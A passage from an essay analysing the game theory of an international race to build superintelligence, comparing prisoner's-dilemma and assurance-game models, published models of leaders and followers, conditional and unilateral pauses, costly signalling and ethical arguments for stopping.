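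The boundary between the two games does not depend on how bad it is to lose, since a side whose rival holds back cannot lose the race. The author correctly concludes that fear of losing never turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it still raises the amount of trust a side needs. With a 20 per cent chance of disaster and the payoffs above, a side should hold back if it is more than 44 per cent sure that its rival will. If losing were five times as bad, it would need to be 71 per cent sure. Two governments in an assurance game could therefore still race because each is so afraid of losing.

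The calculation also assumes that once one side has built the first superintelligence, the losing side's AI can do no further damage. The author acknowledges in a comment that if the losing side's AI could also cause the disaster, holding back might be best even for a side acting alone. Another commenter points out that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing may value winning far more than a government would on its country's behalf.

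### Dangers that remain if the winner keeps control

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues for the same conclusion from two premises that supporters of a race already hold: the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and know this. From these premises, the paper derives three dangers that a country would have to survive, one after another, to win the race.

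The earliest danger is war. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might attack the leader's data centres before superintelligence was built. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States might hide its project, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide construction on that scale. Or its rivals might expect to win, in which case the race would be close and the United States would not have enough of a lead to take time for safety work.

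A country that avoided war would still have to keep control of its AI. An AI able to defeat the world's strongest armed forces would also be the most dangerous to lose control of. Katzke and Futerman add that such a military advantage could arise only if the AI improved very quickly, since slower progress would let other countries keep up. That speed would leave little time to develop ways to control it. Finally, the few people who controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so the project could end the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

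This is a good reply to people who hold both premises. It is a weak reply to someone who expects an AI lead to bring gradual gains, though that person also has less reason to race. The danger to democracy would not deter a ruler who expected to be among the few in control.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational despite the danger. In it, the United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building it if the United States stops. It regards China building superintelligence as being as bad as losing control, so it should build. An agreement that brought China's chance below 10 per cent would make stopping the better choice.

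Such an agreement would not need perfect inspections. Katzke and Futerman give the assurance game payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. A country should then hold back if it is more than 11 per cent sure that its rival will. This threshold depends heavily on the 10, which they chose as an illustration. If joint restraint were worth 3, a country would have to be more than 50 per cent sure.

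Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, move from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game in three steps. They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size.

| Payoff to one side | The racers' view | Risks counted | Prize reduced | Cooperation counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
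| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On this view, a mutual race has a lower payoff because it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including preventive war, deliberate misuse and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Technical alignment work addresses only some of these risks. A race also undermines that work, since a test that finds a system dangerous is of little use if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping.

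Proponents of this view lower their estimate of the prize for racing alone because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone. To dominate, a country might need AI at level 30 on some scale while its rivals are still at level 15, and rivals can close such a gap by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres. Proponents also raise their estimate of the payoff for mutual restraint, because they think countries that cooperate can make AI safer and are less likely to fight.

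Restraint becomes the better reply to restraint only in the final step, which adds the extra value of cooperation. Before that step, racing is never worse than holding back, because it gives the same 3 against a rival that holds back and a better result against one that races. The tables leave out the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. Including it could also have made restraint the better reply, since a lone racer that might cause extinction would get much less than 3.

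Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no opponent is certain to race whatever happens, and they take no position on whether a country should race against one that was. In 2025 they saw no race to AGI under way, since governments were spending little on the most advanced systems and developers were still releasing many of their best models. A country that began to race could therefore push a rival into racing too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (October 2026) still judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

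### A model with a leader and a follower

These arguments treat the rivals as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow one state to be ahead, and calculate how bad a loss of control must be before each state would stop. The two states choose once, at the same time, whether to race or to pause. In this model, a pause delays superintelligence for the sake of safety, but one of the states still builds it eventually. If that state paused, it does so without any risk.

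The result depends on these quantities:

- The capability gap is the leader's head start in computing power, research and wealth. It is zero when the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, lies between 0 and 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, falls on both states. It uses the same scale, so a *C* of 5 is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
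- Uncertainty reflects how little anyone knows about whether and how superintelligence can be built. The greater it is, the less a head start matters.
- The safety level is the chance that a state keeps control if it wins. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so racing carries a 15 per cent risk.

With *s* for a state's own safety level and *r* for its rival's, its expected payoff is:

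chance of winning × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + chance of losing × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

When both states make the same choice, the odds that the leader wins are e^(gap ÷ uncertainty) to 1. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds by e^*B*, where *B* is 0.15 divided by the uncertainty. If the uncertainty is 0.1, *B* is 1.5 and the state's odds rise by a factor of about 4.5. Two equal states that both pause would each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, but if only one races, its chance rises to 82 per cent.

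With *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing, and the payoffs for equal states are:

| Payoff to one state | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

With *C* at 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma, and with *C* at 5 it is an assurance game. With *C* at 10 pausing is dominant, but only narrowly, because pausing alone reduces the risk so little. If both states race, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If only one pauses, its chance of winning falls to 18 per cent, while the risk falls only to 12 per cent.

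Two thresholds for *C* follow from the payoff formula. Let *L* be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. Its best reply to a rival that pauses is to pause too if:

*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

Its best reply to a rival that races is to pause if:

*C* ≥ (0.85*W* ÷ 0.15) × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1

With *W* at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1, these come to 5.18*L* − 1 and 19.73*L* − 1. For equal states *L* is 0.5, so a state should match a rival's pause once *C* reaches about 1.6, but should pause alone only once *C* reaches about 8.9. Between those values, the decision depends on how far the state trusts its rival to pause too. It should be at least 79 per cent sure of this if *C* is 2, but only about 20 per cent sure if *C* is 5.

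With *W* at 1, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. A *C* of 1.6 therefore means that the drop from a safe loss to a catastrophe is 1.6 times as large as the drop from a safe win to a safe loss. An official who thinks that nothing would matter after losing to China, as Bessent has said, has a *C* close to zero and will want to race. Someone with a *C* of 8.9 thinks that losing safely to a rival is far closer to winning than to catastrophe.

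### What a head start changes

A gap of 0.1 gives the leader a 73 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The thresholds then move apart, and a larger gap moves them further:

| Value of *C* needed | Equal states | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader matches a pause | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Leader pauses alone | 8.9 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Follower matches a pause | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
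| Follower pauses alone | 8.9 | 13.4 | 16.4 |

The leader has less to gain by cutting corners because it will probably win anyway, while the follower will probably lose unless it cuts corners. This is the most serious difficulty for the assurance reading, since the follower has the most to gain from racing and most needs persuading to stop.

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four situations according to which outcomes are equilibria. With a gap of 0.1, both states race when *C* is below 2.8, a situation they call "Preemption", which includes the prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is between 2.8 and 4.3, the states are in "Trust", an assurance game in which they may both pause or both race. Above 4.3 they are in "Safe Harmony", where both pause. The fourth situation, "Subversion", arises only when the gap is larger than about 0.13. In it, the leader pauses even though it knows the follower will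 race on, as happens with a gap of 0.2 and *C* between 1.4 and 3.6.

The follower's threshold of 13.4 applies only if the leader is racing. Once *C* passes 4.3, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower will match that pause at any *C* above 2.8. So both states pause at any *C* above 4.3 without needing to trust each other, whereas equal states would need trust up to 8.9. A moderate head start thus makes a joint pause harder to reach when the danger is small and easier when it is large, provided that both governments judge the danger alike.

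A smaller prize makes pausing easier for everyone. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, meaning the loser keeps some of the benefits, the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Uncertainty has a stronger effect on the decision to pause alone. If uncertainty doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the thresholds are 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners helps less when luck decides more of the outcome.

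### Where the 15 per cent comes from

Roussel and colleagues chose 15 per cent after looking at surveys. Median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 per cent. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent. But these forecasts are about how advanced AI will turn out in general, whereas the figure in the model should be the extra risk that a country takes by racing instead of pausing.

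Changing the figure does not simply make pausing more or less attractive, because the same number also determines how much speed a racing state gains. These are the thresholds for equal states, with *W* at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1:

| Risk from racing | Matches a pause | Pauses alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

As the risk rises, a state becomes more willing to match a pause and less willing to pause alone. In this model, a state that accepts a 30 per cent risk moves so fast that a cautious rival has almost no chance against it. If taking more risk did not make a state faster, both thresholds would fall, to 0.3 and 3.1. The value of a lone pause therefore depends on how much time careless work saves, which surveys of experts' fears cannot measure.

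The assumption that a pause removes all risk also favours pausing. If a state that paused still had a 5 per cent chance of losing control, and nothing else changed, *C* would have to reach 2.7 instead of 1.6 before equal states matched each other's pauses.

### When governments disagree about the danger

Roussel and colleagues treat *C* as a fact that both states know. In practice, each government acts on its own estimate. Suppose the gap is 0.1 and the leader puts *C* at 5 while the follower puts it at 2. The leader stops alone because its estimate is above 4.3, and the follower keeps racing because its estimate is below 2.8. If the leader put *C* at 3.5, both would race, as in the earlier example where the two sides put the harm at 6 and 4. Trusting the other side's honesty would not change either result.

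Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. This may make preventive war less likely, but it may also lead states to underestimate the risk of losing control. If one government takes the threat seriously and the other does not, Katzke and Futerman's arguments fail because they assume that states are well informed.

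Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public are becoming more worried. They cite open letters by scientists, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the declaration about catastrophic risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. These show concern, but none of them weighs the danger against the value of winning, the comparison that *C* measures.

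According to the forum post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis say only that it is not zero. By the post's numbers, if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma ends when the chance of disaster reaches 10 per cent. Amodei nevertheless opposes a halt, partly because he expects great benefits from AI. The post leaves out what people would lose by waiting, because it gives a world without superintelligence a payoff of zero however long it lasts.

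### When developers copy whoever is winning

Governments and companies may simply imitate rivals that seem to be doing well, rather than calculate their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who, over time, tend to copy those who earn more. Pairs of developers race through a series of rounds towards a large final prize, and earn smaller sums along the way. Careful developers pay for safety in every round. Careless ones avoid that cost and move faster, but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains.

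When the prize is close, the smaller sums hardly matter by comparison. Suppose careless work is *v* times as fast as careful work. Two careful developers share the prize, as do two careless ones, who reach it sooner. A careful developer gets nothing against a careless one. Developers are better off if they are all careful than if they are all careless when the risk of a setback from careless work is above 1 − 1/*v*. But careful work spreads through the population only if that risk is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), because careless developers also profit from beating careful ones. If careless work is one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent.

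When the risk is below 33 per cent, careless developers do better and the population as a whole gains from their carelessness. Above 78 per cent, careful work spreads without any regulation. Developers end up with a result that is worse for all of them only between these two levels. By the model's payoffs, a developer facing a careful rival gains by being careless only if the risk is below 1 − 1/(2*v*), or 67 per cent. So from 33 to 67 per cent, developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. From 67 to 78 per cent, they are in an assurance game, where everyone being careful is an equilibrium, but careless work still spreads because developers copy whatever does well against a mixture of rivals.

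When the prize is far off, income from each round matters more, and careful work dominates under a wider range of conditions. Han and colleagues find the opposite dilemma here, in which developers facing a fairly low risk can be more careful than is good for the population, and a regulator would do better to encourage speed. With more than two teams, individual and common interests conflict under a wider range of conditions, because it takes only one careless team to win. They report that in the short race these conclusions still hold when a setback also harms the other developers.

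Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gave people a similar choice. In each round, paired participants chose between safe and unsafe development. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of ending it. A safe choice moved a player one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

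The researchers expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. In a later analysis of 338 participants, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also chose unsafe development more often than those ahead, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

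The experiment supports part of the view that rivals would stop together if they trusted each other, since people were more willing to be careful when their opponent had been careful. It is also evidence against the idea that greater danger alone will make rivals stop. But the participants risked only their own earnings, and a government that feared for its population might respond to danger differently.

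### Choosing more than once

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each state chooses once, so it cannot wait to see what its rival does. They list this as a limitation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Knowledge about safety advances at a steady rate, more slowly than the firms can move. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

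If the risk is low, firms that start level with safety knowledge cannot both keep pace with it in equilibrium, because either would gain by racing. If the risk is in a middle range, there is one equilibrium in which both race and another in which both keep pace with safety, as in an assurance game. If the risk is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Faster progress on safety and greater patience both make restraint easier to sustain. Restraint is also possible in the prisoner's dilemma that Abraham and colleagues describe if countries choose repeatedly.

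Fudenberg and Koh also have an answer to the problem of the follower. In their cooperative equilibrium, the leader slows down and the follower races only until it catches up. Both then advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. The leader has to give up its lead, and it will do so only if safety knowledge is not too far behind. In one example from the middle range, a leader that slows down for a rival that never stops racing ends up with about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. That is a small loss for finding out what the rival will do, though its size depends on the numbers chosen for the example.

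The model assumes that safety knowledge grows at the same rate whether or not the firms pause. Many supporters of continued development think researchers need the most advanced systems to learn how to control them. If they are right, a pause would slow the safety research it is meant to make time for, and both firms would gain less from it.

Firms also have to see each other's progress. Companies often use a new model internally before releasing it, so a rival may learn of a breach late. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range of risk, restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough, because a firm that can hide its work for longer builds a larger lead before its rival responds. If the risk is high enough, both firms can keep to a safe pace however long the delay. But with any delay, it is also an equilibrium for both firms to race, even when the risk is high.

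## The view that one side should stop first

Two rivals can both prefer restraint and still race, because neither wants to slow down alone. When firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn of each other's moves late, neither has a reason to slow down if both are already racing. To end the race, they would have to slow down together, or one would have to go first.

Amodei wants everyone to slow down together. On 6 December 2026 he wrote that the US industry should not pause unless China joined a global pause, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). He called the chances of China joining "very low", "but we should try". The pause would also have to be verifiable, as Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. Supporters of a first move think a side can make others more likely to join by stopping before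 there is an agreement. They propose three different first moves: a trial pause by one company, a national pause to open negotiations with China, and a refusal to build dangerous AI whatever anyone else does.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Irving defends a conditional pause by a single company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The pause could cover only the large training runs that produce frontier models, or also the small experiments that make later models more capable. The company would move its researchers to other work instead of dismissing them, so it would keep its staff and income and could start training again if nobody followed.

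The company also decides for itself what counts as pausing. Irving thinks this makes a lone pause much easier to carry out than a coordinated one, because the company can fit the definition to its existing teams and disrupt its other work less. Over time, it would work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition and make it more compatible with what they do. At first, though, outsiders will find it hard to check a halt defined around one company's teams, and a rival with a different structure will find it hard to copy. A suspicious rival will also notice that if the halt covers only large training runs, the company can keep improving its methods and train a better model as soon as the pause ends.

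The main attraction of stopping first is that a company risks only the lead it loses during the pause. The size of that loss depends on how quickly its rivals catch up. In return, the company may learn whether its rivals were racing only because it was.

### Stopping in order to negotiate

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause to lead to an agreement between governments. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the order of steps it recommends:

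1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. Resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race to superintelligence regardless. Even then, go as slowly as possible without losing to China, and try to slow China down as well.

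The argument for this order starts from how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland does not believe that developers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. Making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. The United States therefore probably cannot reach safety alone, however carefully it uses its lead, and needs an agreement. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown might be enough, since Amodei says little about international coordination in his November essay.

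Both want a verified agreement with China, but they disagree about whether to pause before or after getting one. Even with Lifland's order of steps, pausing first would shrink the American lead while the talks go on, so a Chinese government that would rather catch up than sign has a reason to keep talking. A deadline would help, but it would have to fall while the United States still had enough of a lead to resume development slowly.

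A real government might also carry out only part of the plan. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a critical reply to the writer Leicht, summarises his prediction that politics would produce a "second best" pause, which would be unilateral and lack important measures such as export controls. Leicht thinks this would be worse than no pause. The lack of export controls would be a serious problem for Lifland's third step, which depends on having ways to slow China down. The objection applies more to campaigning for a pause than to the plan itself, and a government that started with export controls in place would largely avoid the problem.

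### Small steps and copied moves

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one side in the Cold War to move first. It would announce a small concession in advance, invite the other side to respond in kind, and carry out the concession on schedule even if the other had not responded. It would then keep making small concessions for a while. If the other side reciprocated, the next steps could be larger. If the other side tried to take advantage, the first side would resist just enough to restore the balance and then return to conciliation. The first side would keep its ability to retaliate throughout, which for Osgood included its nuclear weapons.

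For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to that ability is being able to resume training, which Irving's company preserves by keeping its staff. The AI Futures Project's national pause would be a much larger first step than Osgood recommended. Anthropic's recent steps are closer in size to what he proposed. Lifland estimates that its six-week delay to one training run, while research continues, will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the true figure may be slightly higher. Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. If developers followed that rule as AI began to speed up its own development, Lifland expects it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

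Steps this small do little harm if rivals ignore them, but also little good unless larger ones follow. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace its work, but to reciprocate in Osgood's sense, it would have to actually delay something of its own.

Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, studied how cooperation develops when the same players meet repeatedly. Around 1980 he invited specialists to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another. One of the simplest, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It won again in a second, larger tournament whose entrants knew the result of the first. Tit-for-tat never scores more than its opponent, but it came first on total points because it drew many opponents into cooperating and never lost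 to any opponent by much.

Tit-for-tat cooperates on the first move of a game, but AI developers are already racing. If two tit-for-tat players have both just adopted a technology, each will copy the other and keep using it indefinitely. To break the pattern, one of them has to abstain before the other does. Osgood's method of making several concessions before expecting a response suits this situation better.

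### When restraint lasts

Once both sides have stopped, each still has to find it worthwhile not to start again. Let *T* be the payoff to a lone adopter, *C* the payoff to each side when both abstain, and *P* the payoff to each when both adopt. Suppose both sides abstain until one of them adopts, after which both adopt in every round. The side that breaks the arrangement gains *T* − *C* once and loses *C* − *P* in each later round. If *w* is the chance that another round follows the present one, it can expect *w* ÷ (1 − *w*) later rounds. Restraint is worth keeping if:

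*w* ≥ (*T* − *C*) ÷ (*T* − *P*)

In the first payoff table, where each adopter adds a harm of 4, *T* is 1, *C* is 0 and *P* is −6, so restraint can hold only if the chance of another round is at least 1/7. At exactly 1/7, a side that cheats gains one point now and loses six points in each later round. On average there is one-sixth of a later round, so the expected loss is also one point. Two sides that would certainly adopt if they met only once can therefore both hold back even if they are quite unlikely to meet again.

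We can use the same numbers to work out when a trial pause is worthwhile. While both sides race, each gets −6 per round. A side that pauses alone for one round gets −7, so it loses one point by trying. If its rival follows, both get 0 from then on, a gain of six points per round. Suppose the side that pauses knows by the next round whether its rival is following, and goes back to racing if not. If it expects one more round after the trial, the pause is worthwhile when the rival has more than a one in six chance of following. If the first adopter does all the damage, pausing alone loses five points instead of one, and mutual restraint gains only two points per round instead of six.

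| Chance of being followed that makes a trial pause worthwhile, harm of 4 | One later round expected | Nine later rounds expected |
|---|---|---|
| Each adopter adds harm | 17% | 2% |
| First adopter causes all of it | Never worthwhile | 28% |

A conditional pause therefore makes most sense for a company that believes its own work adds to the danger and that the race will continue for a long time. These figures assume that a side which resumes work returns to the position it held before the pause. If pausing permanently weakens its position, the trial does it more harm.

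The argument fails if one round can decide everything. A side that is about to build an AI strong enough to defeat its rival has little reason to fear retaliation, because there may be no next round. As that moment approaches, *w* falls and *T* rises. If a lone adopter stood to gain 100 instead of 1, the chance of another round would have to be at least 94 per cent for the argument to hold. If this round were certain to be the last, *w* would be 0, and no promise of future cooperation could outweigh even a small gain. A last round that both sides can foresee also undermines cooperation in earlier rounds. Each side expects the other to adopt at the end, so neither has anything to lose by adopting one round sooner, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the present.

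That applies to a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, *T* is less than *C*, so each side prefers to match its rival's restraint even in the last round. Two governments that both expect a decisive AI to escape its builder's control could therefore stop together at the end, provided each trusted the other's judgement of the danger.

All this favours moving early, while many rounds remain. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, prefers careful companies to pause as late as they can, because their researchers could then study alignment with AIs that are close to superintelligence. An early pause might also use up political support, or part of a lead, that would be more valuable later. But companies are most tempted to break an agreement to pause when the pause comes late. People who favour waiting need some reason to expect that the companies will trust each other more by then.

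### What a rival can learn from a pause

In an assurance game, each side would stop if it were sure enough that the other would. Andrew Kydd, an American political scientist, explains in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) how one side can give the other that confidence. Promises do not help much, because a state that planned to exploit its rival's restraint would make the same promises as a sincere one. A concession can help if it gives up so much that an untrustworthy state would not make it, and Kydd calls such a concession a costly signal.

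Suppose a state gains 3 if its rival comes to trust it. A long pause costs a sincere state 1, because it didn't much want to race anyway, and costs a determined racer 4. Halving the costs, perhaps by pausing for half as long, changes who is willing to pause:

| Net gain from pausing | Sincere state | Determined racer |
|---|---|---|
| Long pause | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Pause at half the cost | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

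Only a sincere state makes the long pause, so a rival who sees one knows the state is sincere. The rival learns nothing from the shorter pause, because a racing state makes it too. Osgood's small steps are safe, but a racing state can imitate them without giving up much, so they build trust only if they add up to something it would refuse to do. Anthropic's six-week delay is a weak signal for the same reason, if Lifland is right that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

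A determined racer may also value trust more than a sincere state does, because a trusting rival slows down and is easier to beat. If being trusted were worth 5 to the racer, the racer would make the long pause too. The sincere state would have to pause more than 1.25 times as long, assuming losses rise in proportion to the length of the pause. If trust were worth more than 12 to the racer, no pause would work, because any pause long enough to deter the racer would also make the sincere state lose more than the 3 it stood to gain.

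An imperfect signal can still be useful. Suppose a rival initially sees a 30 per cent chance that the other side is sincere, and every sincere state would pause. If one racer in ten would also pause as a bluff, a pause raises the rival's confidence to 81 per cent. In the earlier assurance game with a harm of 6, the rival needed to be more than 83 per cent sure, so the pause falls just short of persuading it to stop. With a harm of 20, it needed only 25 per cent and would have stopped without the signal. Costly signals therefore matter most when a rival takes the danger seriously but does not regard it as overwhelming.

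One objection to a lone pause is that rivals might take it for a trick. A participant in the online debate *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that a company or country announcing a lone halt "is not credible without assurances", and that the halt would favour the least responsible developers. The example supports the claim about credibility. If a racer could announce a pause and train in secret, it might lose almost nothing instead of 4, and the announcement would prove nothing about its intentions. A lone pause meant to persuade rivals therefore needs inspections, or at least some visible sign such as idle data centres.

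Rivals might also see a pause as a sign of weakness. They may suspect that a company ran out of money or hit a technical problem, or that a government gave in to public pressure, and hold out for more concessions. Osgood's answer was to announce each step in advance and resist any attempt to exploit it. Irving's promise to resume serves a similar purpose. It also helps to pause from a strong position, since a pause is hard to mistake for failure when the side that pauses is ahead and has a successful model in training.

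A country that is far ahead gives up little by pausing for a few months, so its rival learns little about its intentions. To send a strong signal, it may have to pause long enough to endanger its lead, which is what opponents of a one-sided ban fear. The signal also depends on who pauses. If Anthropic stopped while other American companies carried on, officials in Beijing would learn something about Anthropic but very little about the intentions of the United States.

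In a prisoner's dilemma, even a rival that is certain of the other side's sincerity will adopt the technology unless it fears retaliation or some other penalty. In the first payoff table, a lone adopter gets 1 where joint restraint would give it 0, so any penalty above one point would make a rival willing to match restraint. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Lifland would also try to slow China down, but only after talks had failed. The disagreement is about whether Chinese leaders hold back from a deal because they distrust American intentions or because they expect to do better without one. A pause addresses their distrust, while a threat changes what they can expect to gain but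 may also make them more distrustful by suggesting that the United States means to win.

### Knowing when to resume

Irving does not think a company will always accept a conditional pause more readily than an unconditional one, even though it gives up less. The company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence that it can interpret only by using game theory, and he points out that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

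Three months into a company's pause, one rival might have postponed a large training run but continued its small experiments, another might have said that it supports a slowdown in principle, and a third might have said nothing but released no new models. The company could reasonably conclude either that others are following or that nobody is. If it resumes too early, rivals learn that its restraint does not last, but if it waits too long, it falls behind developers that were never going to stop.

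A mistake can also start a cycle of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players. If one wrongly believes the other has cheated, it retaliates. The other retaliates in the next round, and they keep taking turns punishing each other until another mistake stops them. A more forgiving player, who sometimes lets an apparent offence pass, can end the cycle but is easier to exploit.

A company could reduce the problem by publishing its test for resuming before it pauses. It might say, for instance, that it will resume after six months unless at least two named rivals have stopped their largest training runs and let outsiders confirm it. This leaves less to judgement and gives rivals a clear target, but it also lets a rival do only the minimum needed to pass. Governments would find it harder to write such a rule for Lifland's plan, because China may behave the same way for months whether it is determined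 to race or is holding out for better terms.

Resuming after a pause may be difficult even when the decision to resume is clear. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that two forces drive AI: long-run improvement in computer chips, and growing investment. Because investment depends on momentum, wolajacy argues, a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long slump in which only the chips improved. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low. Grace compares refusing to pause because of that risk to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

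Grace's side of this argument is stronger when a whole society stops, because a technology with large benefits will keep attracting people who want to build it. It is less reassuring for a single company, because if Anthropic paused alone, investors could move their money to OpenAI or Google. AI development would continue, but Anthropic might never recover its position. That possibility also makes the pause less useful for bargaining, since rivals have little reason to fear a threat to resume from a company that may be unable to resume.

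### A duty to stop whatever others do

Some people think the case for stopping does not depend on how rivals respond. Mowshowitz holds that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to go on, and ideally should tell everyone else to stop too. He is not a deontologist (someone who judges actions by moral rules instead of by their results), but he thinks building such a thing looks like an evil act by those standards.

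Mowshowitz's position allows exceptions, which a strict duty would not. Suppose that if a careful company left, a careless one would take its place and raise the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 25 per cent. A strict duty would still require the careful company to leave. On his view, the increase might count as the very good reason, but the company would have to show that the increase was real. Much of his argument's practical force comes from placing the burden of proof on those who build.

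Vitalik appeals to a version of the golden rule that he says he learned from Alexander's writing: people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He thinks Plan C, in which the careful companies race now and pause at the last moment, fails this test. Its reasoning is that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that the good side must therefore get there first. Vitalik thinks this is in practice the same plan as an openly nationalistic race, and every side can use the same reasoning. If five developers each race because they believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, and none can easily tell whether it is the exception.

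He also borrows Alexander's distinction between weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence, and weapons that work better for people who are in the right, such as honest argument. A lead in AI is the first kind, because it is as useful to a developer that wrongly believes itself careful as to one that really is. Vitalik says he has only medium confidence in this argument. It is strong against a company whose claim to be more careful rests on its own opinion. It is weaker if outsiders can compare the companies' safety work, because a rule that only the demonstrably safest may continue would not lead everyone to race.

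In the reply that Pace quotes, Alexander says that when attempts at an agreement fail, the next step should not be to press the better side to surrender. Besides war and nuclear weapons, he gives two examples from ordinary life. He thinks American party politics is vicious and dishonest, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and would not ask their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win. He also hates Twitter but stays on it because he thinks bad people would dominate the discussion if honest ones left.

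Pace replies with cases in which the better side also builds the dangerous thing. In one, Mexican drug cartels arm themselves to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. In another, a social network is so addictive that its users are dying, and some people build an equally deadly competitor, which they intend to make safe once everyone has joined. Pace doubts that good intentions excuse the armed citizens or the people building the competing network.

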